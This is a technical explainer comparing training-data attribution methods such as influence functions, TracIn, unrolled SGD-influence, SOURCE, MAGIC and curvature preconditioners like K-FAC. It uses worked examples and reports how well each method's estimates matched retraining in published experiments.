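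Computing the influence doesn't require writing out H⁻¹. Since H is symmetric, G·H⁻¹g_n equals s·g_n, where s = H⁻¹G. Koh and Liang solve for s once per query, then take its dot product with each training example's gradient. They find s with an iterative method that only multiplies H by vectors, or with a faster randomized method that uses the Hessian of one training example at a time.

### Damping

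H has no inverse if any of its eigenvalues is zero, and the derivation doesn't apply if any is negative, because the model is then not at a minimum. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. Damping adds λ to every eigenvalue, so the inverse multiplies a direction with curvature h by 1/(h + λ) instead of 1/h.

With λ = 0.01, the multiplier for a curvature of 10 barely changes. For a curvature of zero, it becomes 100 instead of infinity. For a curvature of −0.005, it goes from −200 to +200, so damping can reverse a direction's effect on the score. To make every eigenvalue positive, λ must be larger than the absolute value of the most negative one.

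Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the current parameters. The score then estimates where the optimum would move under that penalty, which can differ from where it would move under full retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that earlier work found this problem with the standard fixes for a bad Hessian, which move the target away from the leave-one-out effect.

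### How well the estimates matched retraining

Koh and Liang first tested the method where its assumptions hold. They trained a 7,840-parameter logistic regression model, a simple classifier with a convex loss, on 55,000 MNIST digits. They picked a test digit that the model got wrong and found the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects on its loss. They then retrained the model without each of these images in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely, and the faster random method was also accurate.

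Koh and Liang's second test used a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. It had not converged after 500,000 steps, since another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Its Hessian also had negative eigenvalues, so they set the damping to 0.01. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

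To justify using the formula on an unconverged network, they consider a Newton step from the current parameters. Let r be the gradient of the average training loss, which is no longer zero. After example n gains weight ε, the step is approximately

−H⁻¹r − ε H⁻¹g_n

The first part is the training the model still has to do. It is the same for every example, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The second part is the influence formula. The argument drops terms that multiply ε by r, so it works only near a minimum.

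The 0.86 correlation is encouraging, but the test was easier than full retraining. After removing each image, Koh and Liang continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting again from random ones. This measures how the model changes near its current parameters, so it can't show whether an example mattered early on by leading the network to one solution rather than another. The network was also tiny by modern standards.

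A third test examined the need for second derivatives. A support vector machine, another simple classifier, uses a loss with a sharp corner. Influence functions computed directly from this loss greatly overestimated the effects of deleting examples, because the second derivative doesn't show how close an example is to the corner. Koh and Liang kept the trained model but computed influence from a slightly rounded version of the loss, and the correlation with retraining rose to 0.95. Many neural networks have similar corners in their activation functions, so the fix may matter there too.

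### The case for asking what would change

Anyone who plans to delete, correct or add data needs to know how the resulting model will differ. A record of the original run isn't enough to determine this, because it doesn't show what the model would have learned from the remaining data instead. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) therefore treats the effect of altering or removing an example as the principled way to define its impact.

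Koh and Liang's most striking evidence comes from changing the data and retraining. If an altered version of example n has the gradient g_n′, replacing the original moves the parameters by about

−(1/N) H⁻¹(g_n′ − g_n)

They used this idea to attack a classifier that distinguished dogs from fish. They trained only its top layer, using 1,800 images. They then looked for changes to training images, too small for a person to see, that would make the retrained model misclassify a particular test image. Of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, changing one training image worked for 335, and changing ten worked for all but one. Training only the top layer is equivalent to logistic regression, so these results come from a setting that suits the theory.

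Influence functions can also find the cause of a known fault. Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 children who had not been readmitted, so that three of the remaining four had been, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The model's coefficients were much less helpful for finding the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature that marked children.

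### Copies and unfinished training

Garima and colleagues' objection about copies is an old one. Cook had already noted that deleting one case at a time suffers from "masking", in which one influential case hides another. One possible reply is that anyone interested in the copies as a group should ask what happens when all of them are removed.

This reply is a better defense of the counterfactual question than of the formula. With ten copies of the fact and the penalty on θ, the influence estimates for the individual copies add up to 0.0075, but deleting all ten raises the loss by almost 0.5. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the joint effect of related examples is generally larger than the sum of their separate effects. Koh and Liang acknowledge that their method depends on the model not changing much, and they leave open how to estimate the effect of a group such as all the patients from one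 hospital.

The other objection is that influence functions assume convergence. Garima and colleagues write that modern networks are rarely trained "to even moderate-precision convergence", so there is little justification for a formula that assumes a zero gradient. Like TracIn, the leave-one-out effect doesn't need convergence, because we can retrain without an example and compare the two models, however early training stops. The objection therefore applies to influence functions as an estimate of that effect, and only experiments can show how much accuracy they lose.

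### Different counterfactuals

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods often disagree because they estimate different quantities. In their account, we must specify which behaviour to measure, what to do to the example, and how the model responds. A gradient dot product is also counterfactual, since it estimates the effect of one extra training step on the example. An influence function instead estimates the effect of giving the example a tiny extra weight and letting the model settle at a new optimum.

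They tested this on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, using logistic regression, whose unique optimum they could find almost exactly. For each query, they ranked 1,000 training examples and compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. A tiny increase in weight gave almost the same ranking as exact leave-one-out retraining, with τ = 0.980. With a weight 10,000 times as large, τ fell to 0.771.

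The ranking by the exact effect of one gradient step was almost unrelated to the inverse-Hessian ranking (τ = 0.043). The two agreed only 52% of the time on whether an example helped or hurt. They agreed more on the highest-ranked examples, sharing 38% of their top 5%. Since the one-step effects were already exact, approximating them better would not make the rankings agree. Koh and Liang had also found that leaving out H⁻¹ misclassified harmful examples as helpful.

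This supports the defenders' claim that the choice of question matters, but the close match with retraining did not hold for a neural network. Adding weight to an example and leaving it out are nearly equivalent counterfactuals in a convex model, but their rankings were almost unrelated on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with τ of −0.052 and 0.060 at two weights.

Li and colleagues also compared the methods on the practical task of finding wrong labels. They trained a larger network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, a fifth of them mislabelled, and looked for training examples that hurt its performance on 5,000 images with verified labels. Unlike self-influence, this measure depends on the direction of the gradients as well as their length. They scored each method by average precision, which is higher when mislabelled images are nearer the top of the ranking. A random ranking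 scored about 0.2.

When the target was the loss on the verified images, influence functions scored 0.535 and TracIn scored 0.349. When Li and colleagues replaced the loss with the network's raw output for the correct class, TracIn's score rose to 0.602 and that of influence functions fell to 0.421. They then deleted the top 10% of each ranking and retrained. The best version of TracIn raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, and the best version of influence functions raised it by 2.2. TracIn was therefore the better guide to which examples to delete, although influence functions are designed to predict the results of retraining.

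## How the dot product turns into an influence function

The contribution of example n is G·g_n and its influence function is G·H⁻¹g_n, so the two formulas differ only by the inverse Hessian. Gu and colleagues write that once the model has converged, the contribution approximates the influence function with the Hessian set to the identity matrix. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, make the same connection for influence functions with damping.

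### What convergence does and what the identity does

Setting H = I in G·H⁻¹g_n gives the dot product G·g_n, with no other approximation. This algebra holds for any parameters, including those of a model that has barely started training.

The influence function requires convergence because it describes how an optimum moves as an example gains weight. Away from an optimum, we can still compute G·H⁻¹g_n, but it no longer measures how a trained model would move. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) proves that it then has a weaker meaning, describing how the nearby point with the same leftover gradient moves as the example gains weight. The dot product does not require convergence.

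If the Hessian is any positive multiple of the identity, H = cI, each influence score is the dot product divided by c. Dividing by c changes the sizes of the scores but not their signs or order, and the LDS would be the same for both methods.

For a single query, the ranking stays the same under an even weaker condition, that G is an eigenvector of H. H⁻¹G is then G divided by the curvature in that direction, which rescales every score equally, even if curvature differs greatly between directions. A query whose gradient lies along another eigenvector has a different divisor, so scores for the two queries are not comparable. Most gradients mix directions of high and low curvature, and then the ranking can change.

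Whether H is close to cI also depends on the units of the parameters. The valley from earlier has curvatures of 10 along a and 0.1 along b. If the model stores b′ = b/10 instead of b, it can represent exactly the same functions, but the curvature along b′ is 10, so the valley becomes a round bowl. The second entry of each gradient also grows tenfold, so the earlier pair, G = (1, 1) and g = (5, −1), becomes (1, 10) and (5, −10).

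The dot product of this pair is 4 in the old units and −95 in the new ones, while the influence score is −9.5 in both. A change of units can therefore reverse the sign of a dot product but doesn't change the influence function. The dot product should change, because gradient descent takes different steps in the new units. But the optimum of the training loss is the same model in any units, so a score that depends on the units can't in general predict the result of retraining to the optimum.

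### Why the scores of a converged model cancel

If training minimises the plain average loss, convergence means that the example gradients add up to zero. Taking the dot product of that sum with G gives

Σ G·g_n = 0

Multiplying by H⁻¹ first gives the same result for influence functions. If the examples have weights γ_n, then Σ γ_n g_n = 0, and the weighted contributions sum to zero. This also follows from the result that the desired loss falls at a speed equal to the weighted average contribution, because that speed is zero once the model has stopped moving.

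A positive score at convergence therefore means that giving the example more weight, at the expense of the others, would lower the desired loss. It doesn't measure how much the example helped the model reach convergence. In the one-parameter model with training targets of 1 and 3, which settles at θ = 2, a query with a target of 2.5 has a gradient G of −0.5, so the example with target 3 scores 0.5 and the example with target 1 scores −0.5.

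At the start of training, with θ = 0, G was −2.5 and the example gradients were −1 and −3. Their contributions were 2.5 and 7.5, both positive because both examples pulled the model towards the query's target. The example with target 1 is correct and was useful then. Its score is negative at the end only because it now pulls the model away from the query's target.

TracIn's scores are meant to add up to the whole fall in the query's loss, and a converged checkpoint contributes nothing to this total. Garima and colleagues expect the gradients at such a checkpoint to be tiny. In this example they cancel each other out instead, so the checkpoint still changes the scores of individual examples but not their sum.

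With a penalty on the parameters, the example gradients no longer cancel out, because their sum balances the penalty's gradient. This is why the ten copies of a fact in the earlier penalty example could all have positive influence scores.

Every score at convergence is zero in two cases. The first is when the desired loss is the training loss, because G is then zero. At a minimum of the loss, a small parameter change in any direction has no first-order effect on it. Neither method can then identify which example matters most for the average training loss, which is another reason to choose a separate desired loss.

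In the other case, the model fits every example perfectly, so each g_n is zero and so is each estimated influence. That estimate is right for a fact that appears twice, since deleting one copy changes nothing, but it can be badly wrong for a fact that appears only once. Suppose a parameter b starts at 0 and only one example affects it, with a loss of ½(b − 1)². Training to convergence takes b to 1 whatever positive weight the example has, so a small reweighting has no effect. Deleting the example leaves b at 0 and raises its loss from 0 to 0.5.

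### Following one step to the end of training

We can connect the two scores without assuming convergence by unrolling, which means following the effect of one training step through the rest of the run. In *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) compared a real training run with an imagined one that leaves out example n but otherwise uses the same starting parameters and the same batches in the same order. They called the resulting difference in parameters SGD-influence, after stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains on small random batches.

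Let δ_t be the parameters of the run without n minus those of the real run, just before step t. Suppose that training uses n once, at step s, in a batch of b examples. The real run moves by −(η_s/b) g_n because of this example and the other run doesn't, so

δ_{s+1} = (η_s/b) g_n

After that, both runs train on the same batches but from slightly different points. To first order, their gradients at step t differ by H_t δ_t, where H_t is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. The next step therefore changes the gap to

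δ_{t+1} ≈ δ_t − η_t H_t δ_t = (I − η_t H_t) δ_t

Every later step multiplies the gap by another factor of this kind. If G_T is the gradient of the desired loss at the end of training, the estimated effect of leaving out n is

score of n = G_T · (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) (η_s/b) g_n

If training uses the example several times, we add up one such term for each use. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) uses the same product and credits it to Hara and colleagues.

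In a direction with curvature σ, each factor is 1 − ησ. If ησ is between 0 and 1, the gap shrinks at every step because later training moves both runs towards the same point. The gap stays the same in a flat direction and grows where the curvature is negative.

In the duplicated-fact example, the learning rate is 0.5 and the curvature is 1, so every factor is 0.5. Skipping the first step on copy A leaves the parameter 0.5 behind where it would have been, and after five more steps the gap shrinks to 1/64. TracIn's first-order formula credits that step with 0.5, based on its effect at the time, while unrolling counts only the effect that remains at the end.

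### What TracIn leaves out

If we drop the factors, the score becomes (η_s/b) G_T·g_n. This differs from TracIn only in using the query's gradient from the finished model instead of from step s, when training used the example. If the gradients hardly change during training, the two scores are nearly the same. Bae and colleagues describe an earlier method, Hydra, that keeps the final query gradient and sets the Hessian to zero.

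Applying the factors to G_T instead of g_n gives a vector that describes how the query's final loss depends on the parameters just after step s, given the remaining training. Unrolling takes the dot product of this vector with the example gradient, while TracIn uses the gradient of the query's loss at step s instead of this vector.

Schioppa and colleagues criticise TracIn for this omission. They argue that its sum treats each step's effect as separate, although changing one step also changes every later one. They derive the missing term, which contains the Hessian. Their criticism is right if TracIn is supposed to predict the result of retraining, but it doesn't affect TracIn as a record of the original run.

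Hara and colleagues also showed how to compute the unrolled scores for all training examples at once. During training, their method saves the parameters, learning rate and batch of every step. It then works backwards from the last step, updating a vector u that starts as G_T. At each step it adds (η_t/b) u·g_n to the score of every example in the batch, then replaces u with u − η_t H_t u.

To check the scores against retraining, they used training sets of only 200 examples, which let them rerun SGD without each example in turn. Their neural network had two layers of eight units. They report that the method identified influential examples accurately, and that removing the examples it suggested improved larger models for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Storing every step is a serious obstacle for large models. In 2024, Bae and colleagues knew of no exact unrolling on a network with more than about 300,000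 parameters.

### From a single step to the inverse Hessian

To see how the factors produce an inverse Hessian, suppose that H, the gradients and the learning rate stay fixed. Each step uses the whole training set, and example n has a little extra weight at every step. The push from the last step has had no time to shrink, the push from the step before has shrunk once, and so on. After T steps, the total effect is

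score of n = G · η[I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + … + (I − ηH)^(T−1)] g_n

This is a geometric series. In a direction with curvature σ, it adds up to a weight of

(1 − (1 − ησ)^T) / σ

The dot product and the influence function are the short-run and long-run limits of the same formula. If ησT is small, the weight is about ηT in every direction, so the score is about ηT times the dot product. For a single step, the score is exactly η G·g_n. If ησ is between 0 and 2, the weight approaches 1/σ as training continues, and the score approaches the influence function.

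Suppose a model minimizes the total loss on three training examples. The Hessian has curvatures of 10 and 0.1, as in the valley, and the learning rate is 0.05. The gradient of the desired loss is G = (1, 0.5). The gradients of the three examples are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1), which add up to zero.

The dot products are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and −1.5 for C. The influence functions are 0.1, 5 and −5.1. Giving one example slightly more weight and continuing to train produces these scores, in units of loss per unit of extra weight:

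| Steps | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.025 | −0.075 |
| 3 | 0.088 | 0.075 | −0.162 |
| 4 | 0.094 | 0.099 | −0.193 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 1.971 | −2.071 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 4.967 | −5.067 |
| No limit | 0.100 | 5.000 | −5.100 |

After one step, the scores are the dot products multiplied by 0.05. B overtakes A at step 4. A moves the model along the steep direction, where the other examples' gradients soon counteract the change, so A's effect stops growing almost at once. B moves it along the flat direction, where the model is still moving after hundreds of steps. If we leave out the curvature factors, A's score is twice B's however long training lasts. After 100 steps, A's score would be 5, which is 50 times too high, and B's would be 2.5, about a quarter too high.

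Training also converges faster in some directions than in others. In the example, the score after 100 steps has reached its limit along the steep axis but only 39% of its limit along the flat one. Real networks have many nearly flat directions, so even after a long run, the score along some of them may be closer to the dot product than to the influence function.

Unrolling and the inverse Hessian give very different weights to a direction with negative curvature. With σ = −0.1 and the same learning rate, the unrolled weight after 1,000 steps is about 1,460, because the gap between the two runs grows by 0.5% at every step. The inverse Hessian gives that direction a weight of −10, which is wrong in both sign and size.

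Influence function computations often use the same series to multiply a vector by H⁻¹, adding its terms one at a time, as Koh and Liang's randomized method does. The first term alone gives a multiple of the plain dot product. Wang and colleagues note that the full calculation can take thousands of iterations, and that stopping after J iterations of size α has roughly the same effect as adding damping of 1/(αJ). Stopping too early therefore gives a result between an influence function and a dot product.

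### SOURCE, a compromise between the two

Bae and colleagues used the geometric series to build a method called SOURCE, which estimates the result of unrolling from a few checkpoints. They average over random batch orders, so the method doesn't need to know when training used each example. They also divide the run into segments and treat the average gradients and Hessian as constant within each one. For a segment of K steps, the weight of a direction with curvature σ is

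(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

This is close to the earlier formula when ησ is small. It is also roughly equal to 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK), the weight in a damped influence function. The damped weight can be up to 23% too low, but both have the same limits in steep and flat directions. With a single segment, SOURCE is therefore approximately an influence function whose damping depends on the length of training.

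Besides making the Hessian invertible, damping corresponds to the length of the training run, with shorter runs matching stronger damping. For 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.05, λ is 0.2. When λ is much larger than every eigenvalue, H + λI is close to λI, so the influence function is approximately the dot product divided by λ. As the run gets longer, λ shrinks and the damped inverse approaches the full inverse Hessian.

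Using several segments allows for changes in curvature and gradients during training, and makes it possible to study data used at an early stage. Each later segment multiplies the earlier effect by e^(−ηKσ), so effects in high-curvature directions fade first. Suppose that, after the first 100 steps in the example above, training continues for another 100 steps on other data with the same curvature. A's effect almost disappears, while B keeps about 61% of its score.

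In their experiments, Bae and colleagues usually gave SOURCE six checkpoints in three segments. They gave TracIn the same checkpoints and computed influence functions from the final model. The tasks ranged from small regression problems to fine-tuning GPT-2, and the main measure was the LDS on random halves of the data. With one trained model per task, SOURCE scored higher than TracIn and influence functions. With each method's scores averaged over ten trained models, SOURCE came first on every task except CIFAR-10.

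In one of two tests that went beyond the normal use of influence functions, the team corrupted 30% of the targets or labels in two datasets and stopped training after three passes through the data. SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn, although they had done better than TracIn on the fully trained models. The series predicts this result, because after a short run an undamped or weakly damped inverse Hessian puts too much weight on flat directions in which the model has had little time to move.

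In the other test, they trained networks on one dataset and then another, and measured how removing data from the first stage affected the final model. One version used digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees in the first stage and by 30 degrees in the second. SOURCE treated the stages as separate segments, while influence functions had to pool the data as if the final model were optimal for both. SOURCE again did well, and its scores from a single model usually beat the other methods' scores averaged over ten models.

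These results support the idea that both curvature and training time matter. It is less clear how much each contributes, because SOURCE also averages information from several checkpoints, which the influence functions didn't use. With six checkpoints, SOURCE's main computations take about six times as long as those of an influence function with the same Hessian approximation. All the methods were much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example than the effect of removing half the data.

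### Differentiating through the whole run

SOURCE replaces the changing Hessians with averages. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, instead compute the exact derivative of the final loss with respect to each example's weight. Their method works backwards through the training run, applying the chain rule to each update, including changes to the internal memory of optimisers such as Adam. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) calls this derivative a metagradient, because it is a gradient through the entire training procedure. As with any influence function, its predictions are exact only for tiny changes in weight.

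Ilyas and Engstrom also changed the question to how a particular model would have turned out with different training data, given the same starting parameters and data order. Retraining on the same subset then always gives the same result, so random variation doesn't limit the score.

They tested MAGIC by removing random subsets containing 1% of the training data. For a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions, the LDS was 0.97, and the existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the actual size of the changes in loss, whereas the other methods' predictions had the wrong scale.

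These scores show that a first-order estimate can be almost perfect for a network that is far from convex. The earlier failures of influence functions therefore don't prove that small reweightings are useless for predicting deletions. But the comparison favours MAGIC, because the other methods predict the average result over many runs, while the test used a single run with a fixed seed. Removing 1% of the data is also an easier test than the usual removal of half. MAGIC's accuracy declined as the removed share rose to 20%, because the loss doesn't change linearly as the example weights move further from 1.

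Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, that was about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, much faster than the existing methods in the comparison. For thousands of queries, the existing methods are faster. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* treats attribution for many queries as recovering a matrix with a row for each query and a column for each training example.

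The method also needs smooth training, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double its effect. Many standard training procedures don't satisfy this, and adapting them can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred steps of ordinary training first was often enough, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps.

### When the run is long or the optimiser is not SGD

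Small errors and small differences between runs can both grow over a long training run. Schioppa and colleagues prove a limit on how fast two runs with slightly different losses can drift apart. In their experiments with BERT and an image classifier, first-order predictions became less accurate as training continued. The most negative eigenvalue of the image classifier's Hessian was about −5. At a learning rate of 0.01, a gap between two runs along that eigenvector would grow by 5% a step, or more than a hundredfold in 100 steps. Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores can predict the effect of a limited amount of fine-tuning, but not of retraining in general.

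MAGIC's results contradict the broadest version of that conclusion, since it predicted the effects of removing data from complete training runs. A later test suggests that the length of the run still matters. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic and used MAGIC to score blocks of 512 tokens. For a model with 86 million parameters, the running derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step back through the run. Over 30,518 steps, even the lower rate multiplies the derivative by about 10⁵³, and 44.7% of the blocks had no finite score.

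Limiting the size of the derivative gave every block a finite score, but the LDS was only 0.22 with one random seed and 0.17 with another. Each figure comes from 12 retrained subsets, so the true correlation could still be moderate, but not close to 0.96. Scores over short stretches of training were much better. With a 152-million-parameter model, the median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four 100-step windows and at least 0.99 in three of them. It fell to −0.08 in one 400-step test with an 86-million-parameter model, but that test also used smaller batches.

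Lee and colleagues also scored the same blocks with the gradient dot product at a single checkpoint, and its LDS was near zero. The series implies that the dot product should work if training is short enough, so 100 steps were evidently too many here. Curvature may not be the only cause, because a single checkpoint also misses changes in the gradients during the window and any rescaling by the optimiser.

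The product of (I − ηH) factors assumes plain SGD, but engineers train most modern models with AdamW, whose rescaled steps also depend on running averages of past gradients. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for AdamW and compares both formulas with the real effect of leaving an example out of one training step. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.00001, the rank correlation with the real effect was 0.48 for the SGD formula and 0.84 for the AdamW formula.

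Matching the formula to the optimiser did not always make the score accurate. For a small image network trained on MNIST, the AdamW formula reached 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 but only 0.09 at 0.001. The remaining error came mostly from the first-order estimate of how the parameters change, and it grew with the learning rate and the number of remaining training steps. An unrolled score can therefore include all the curvature and still poorly predict the result of training without the example.

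The table lists what each score assumes. "Plain SGD" means the formula omits any rescaling by the optimiser, though this can often be added.

| Score | What it estimates | Needs convergence? | Curvature | Other main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product at one model | Fall in the desired loss from one small step | No | None | Plain SGD |
| TracIn | Total of the immediate falls at the steps that used the example | No | None | Small steps; plain SGD; in practice, a few checkpoints represent the whole run |
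| Influence function | Effect of a small change in weight on the optimum | Yes | Inverse Hessian, usually damped | Retraining reaches the nearby optimum; deletion is a small change |
| Dot product as a substitute for the influence function | The same effect, up to a constant factor | Yes | H = cI, or G is an eigenvector of H | Same as for the influence function |
| SGD-influence | Effect of leaving the example out of the same run | No | Hessian of each batch | Small change in the parameters; plain SGD; saved parameters from every step |
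| SOURCE | Average effect over random batch orders | No | Constant within each segment | Average gradients constant within each segment; steps statistically independent |
| MAGIC | Effect of a small change in weight in the same run | No | Exact at every step | Smooth training; fixed seed and data order; only a small share of the data removed |

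## Does leaving out curvature change the answer?

In their 2017 paper, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7 in MNIST. They then scored each training image's influence on a test image of a 7, both with and without the inverse Hessian. Every 7 in the training data looked helpful and every 1 looked harmful when they left out the inverse Hessian, but many of the 7s turned out to be harmful when they included it.

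The plain gradient dot product could not have found them. For this model, it equals the two examples' errors multiplied together, times the dot product of their images. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images isn't either, and the sign of the score depends only on whether the labels match.

A two-pixel example shows what the Hessian adds. Suppose the two pixels are usually bright together, and the Hessian has 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. A test image of a 7 has pixel values (1, 0.2), and a training image of a 7 has (0.2, 1). Leaving out the errors, which only rescale the score here, the dot product is 0.4. With H⁻¹ in between, it is −1.2. The other training images strongly constrain the sum of the two weights, where the curvature is 1.8, but hardly constrain their difference, where it is 0.2. The training image pushes this difference the wrong way for the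 test image, and the other images do little to counter it.

### Long gradients and RelatIF

Examples with long gradients can dominate influence scores as well as plain dot products, because doubling the length of g_n doubles G·H⁻¹g_n for every query. The same outliers and mislabelled examples can therefore rank near the top for queries that have little in common.

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured this overlap in *RelatIF* by using influence functions to list the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images, on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The lists could have contained 50,000 different images but contained only 4,869. The network gave the correct labels of these images an average probability of only 0.511, so many of them were hard or unusual cases.

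Their remedy is to limit how much the model may change. They ask which example, when reweighted, changes the query's loss most for a fixed amount of change in the model. If that amount is the distance the parameters move, the score is

G·H⁻¹g_n / |H⁻¹g_n|

For a given query, this ranks examples by the cosine between G and H⁻¹g_n. If the limit is instead on the expected squared change in the loss over the model's own predictions, the score is

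G·H⁻¹g_n / √(g_n·H⁻¹g_n)

The denominator is the square root of the example's influence on itself. When H = I, both formulas rank examples by the ordinary cosine between the two gradients. On CIFAR-10, RelatIF's lists contained about 26,400 different images, and the network gave their labels an average probability of 0.928.

These images illustrate a prediction better, but removing them changes the model less. Barshan and colleagues retrained an MNIST classifier without the top example for each of 100 test images. Removing the examples chosen by influence functions changed the training losses by 0.879 on average (root mean square), and removing RelatIF's choices had about a tenth of that effect. Unnormalised scores are therefore better for finding influential outliers to delete. As with the cosine, there is also less reason to add up normalised scores to predict the effect of removing a group.

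### Adam's scaling

A matrix placed between the two gradients is called a preconditioner. The inverse Hessian is one example, and the identity matrix, which changes nothing, is another. The optimiser Adam supplies a third at almost no cost, because it already keeps a running average, v, of each parameter's squared gradient and divides the parameter's step by √v. If we ignore Adam's averaging of past gradients and treat v as fixed, a step on example n lowers the desired loss by about

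η Σ G_i g_{n,i} / √v_i, summing over the parameters i

This estimates the immediate effect of an Adam step, as the plain dot product does for a step of SGD.

Some methods divide both gradients by √v, so each parameter's term in the dot product is divided by v. This removes the dependence on parameter units that reversed the sign of a dot product in the two-parameter valley. If a change of units makes a parameter's gradients ten times as large, its term grows a hundredfold in the plain dot product and tenfold if only one gradient is divided by √v. If both are divided, the term stays the same, as it should in an estimate of retraining. But v has a separate value for each parameter, so it can't represent a pair of weights like those in the two-pixel example, where the sum is tightly constrained and the difference isn't.

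Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, describe an open-source attribution library that offers scaling by Adam's averages as an option.

### TrackStar

TrackStar, a method from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), uses the gradients' autocorrelation, which includes the links between parameters:

R = average of g_n g_nᵀ over the training examples

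Each entry of R is the average product of two entries of the gradient. Putting R⁻¹ between the gradients reduces the weight of directions in which many examples have large gradients. TrackStar also normalises the result, which gives

G·R⁻¹g_n / √((G·R⁻¹G)(g_n·R⁻¹g_n))

For a single query, this gives the same ranking as RelatIF's second formula with R in place of H. The method compresses the gradients with random projections, then computes R from the compressed gradients in a single pass over the data. It also mixes the autocorrelation of the queries' gradients into R, to give less weight to directions the queries share. The original version also divides gradients by the optimiser's squared-gradient averages. The TrackStar paper applied the method to an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 365 million passages of web text, without first narrowing the candidates by keyword.

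R is only a rough substitute for the Hessian, because it also grows with the noise in the labels. In the one-parameter model with training targets of 1 and 3, the example gradients at the optimum are +1 and −1. Their average square is 1, which equals the curvature. If the targets are 0 and 4 instead, the gradients are +2 and −2 and their average square is 4, but the curvature is still 1.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

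K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) avoids this problem by averaging over labels drawn from the model's predictions instead of the observed labels. For the usual classification loss, this gives the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the Hessian we would get if the network's outputs changed linearly with its parameters. This matrix never has negative eigenvalues.

The full matrix is still far too large, so K-FAC makes two more simplifications. It ignores curvature that links different layers, and within each layer it treats the input, a, as statistically independent of the gradient with respect to the output, b. It then needs only two small matrices per layer:

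A = average of a aᵀ, and S = average of b bᵀ

With g_n written as a table that has a row for each input and a column for each output, a layer's part of the score is

G·(A⁻¹ g_n S⁻¹)

A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has about 590,000 weights, and its block of the curvature matrix has about 350 billion entries. The K-FAC factors A and S together have 1.2 million entries. In practice, K-FAC also adds damping.

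K-FAC's independence assumption can make its curvature estimate too small or too large. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and a and b are both 2 for half the examples and both 0 for the rest. The averages of a² and b² are both 2, so K-FAC estimates a curvature of 4, but the true value, the average of a²b², is 8. If a were instead 0 whenever b was 2, and 2 whenever b was 0, K-FAC would still estimate 4, but the true value would be 0.

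EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC, keeps the same axes but measures the average squared gradient along each of them, which takes another pass over the data. It gets 8 and 0 right. In larger layers the axes can be wrong too, and EK-FAC doesn't correct them.

| Score | Between the two gradients | What it corrects | What it still ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | Nothing | Nothing | Curvature, gradient length |
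| Cosine | Nothing, then division by both lengths | Long gradients | Curvature |
| Adam-scaled | 1/√v for each parameter | The optimiser's step sizes | Links between parameters |
| RelatIF | H⁻¹, then division by the example's overall effect | Curvature, long gradients | Errors in the approximation of H |
| TrackStar | R⁻¹, then normalisation | Directions shared by many gradients, long gradients | The difference between label noise and curvature |
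| K-FAC | A⁻¹ and S⁻¹ for each layer | Curvature within layers | Links between layers, dependence of b on a |
| EK-FAC | K-FAC's axes with measured curvatures | K-FAC's errors in size | Links between layers, errors in the axes |

### Do better Hessians predict retraining better?

Influence functions rest on assumptions that neural networks break, so a more accurate inverse Hessian may not give a more accurate estimate of an example's contribution. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Hessians Matter*, using networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained the networks on 1,617 tiny images of digits, and for each setting retrained them on 100 random halves of the data with 50 random seeds per half.

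Better approximations of the Hessian gave a higher LDS. The exact Hessian had the highest score or roughly tied for it, followed by the full Gauss–Newton matrix, the Gauss–Newton matrix without cross-layer terms, EK-FAC, and K-FAC. The differences were larger in deeper networks and smaller near convergence.

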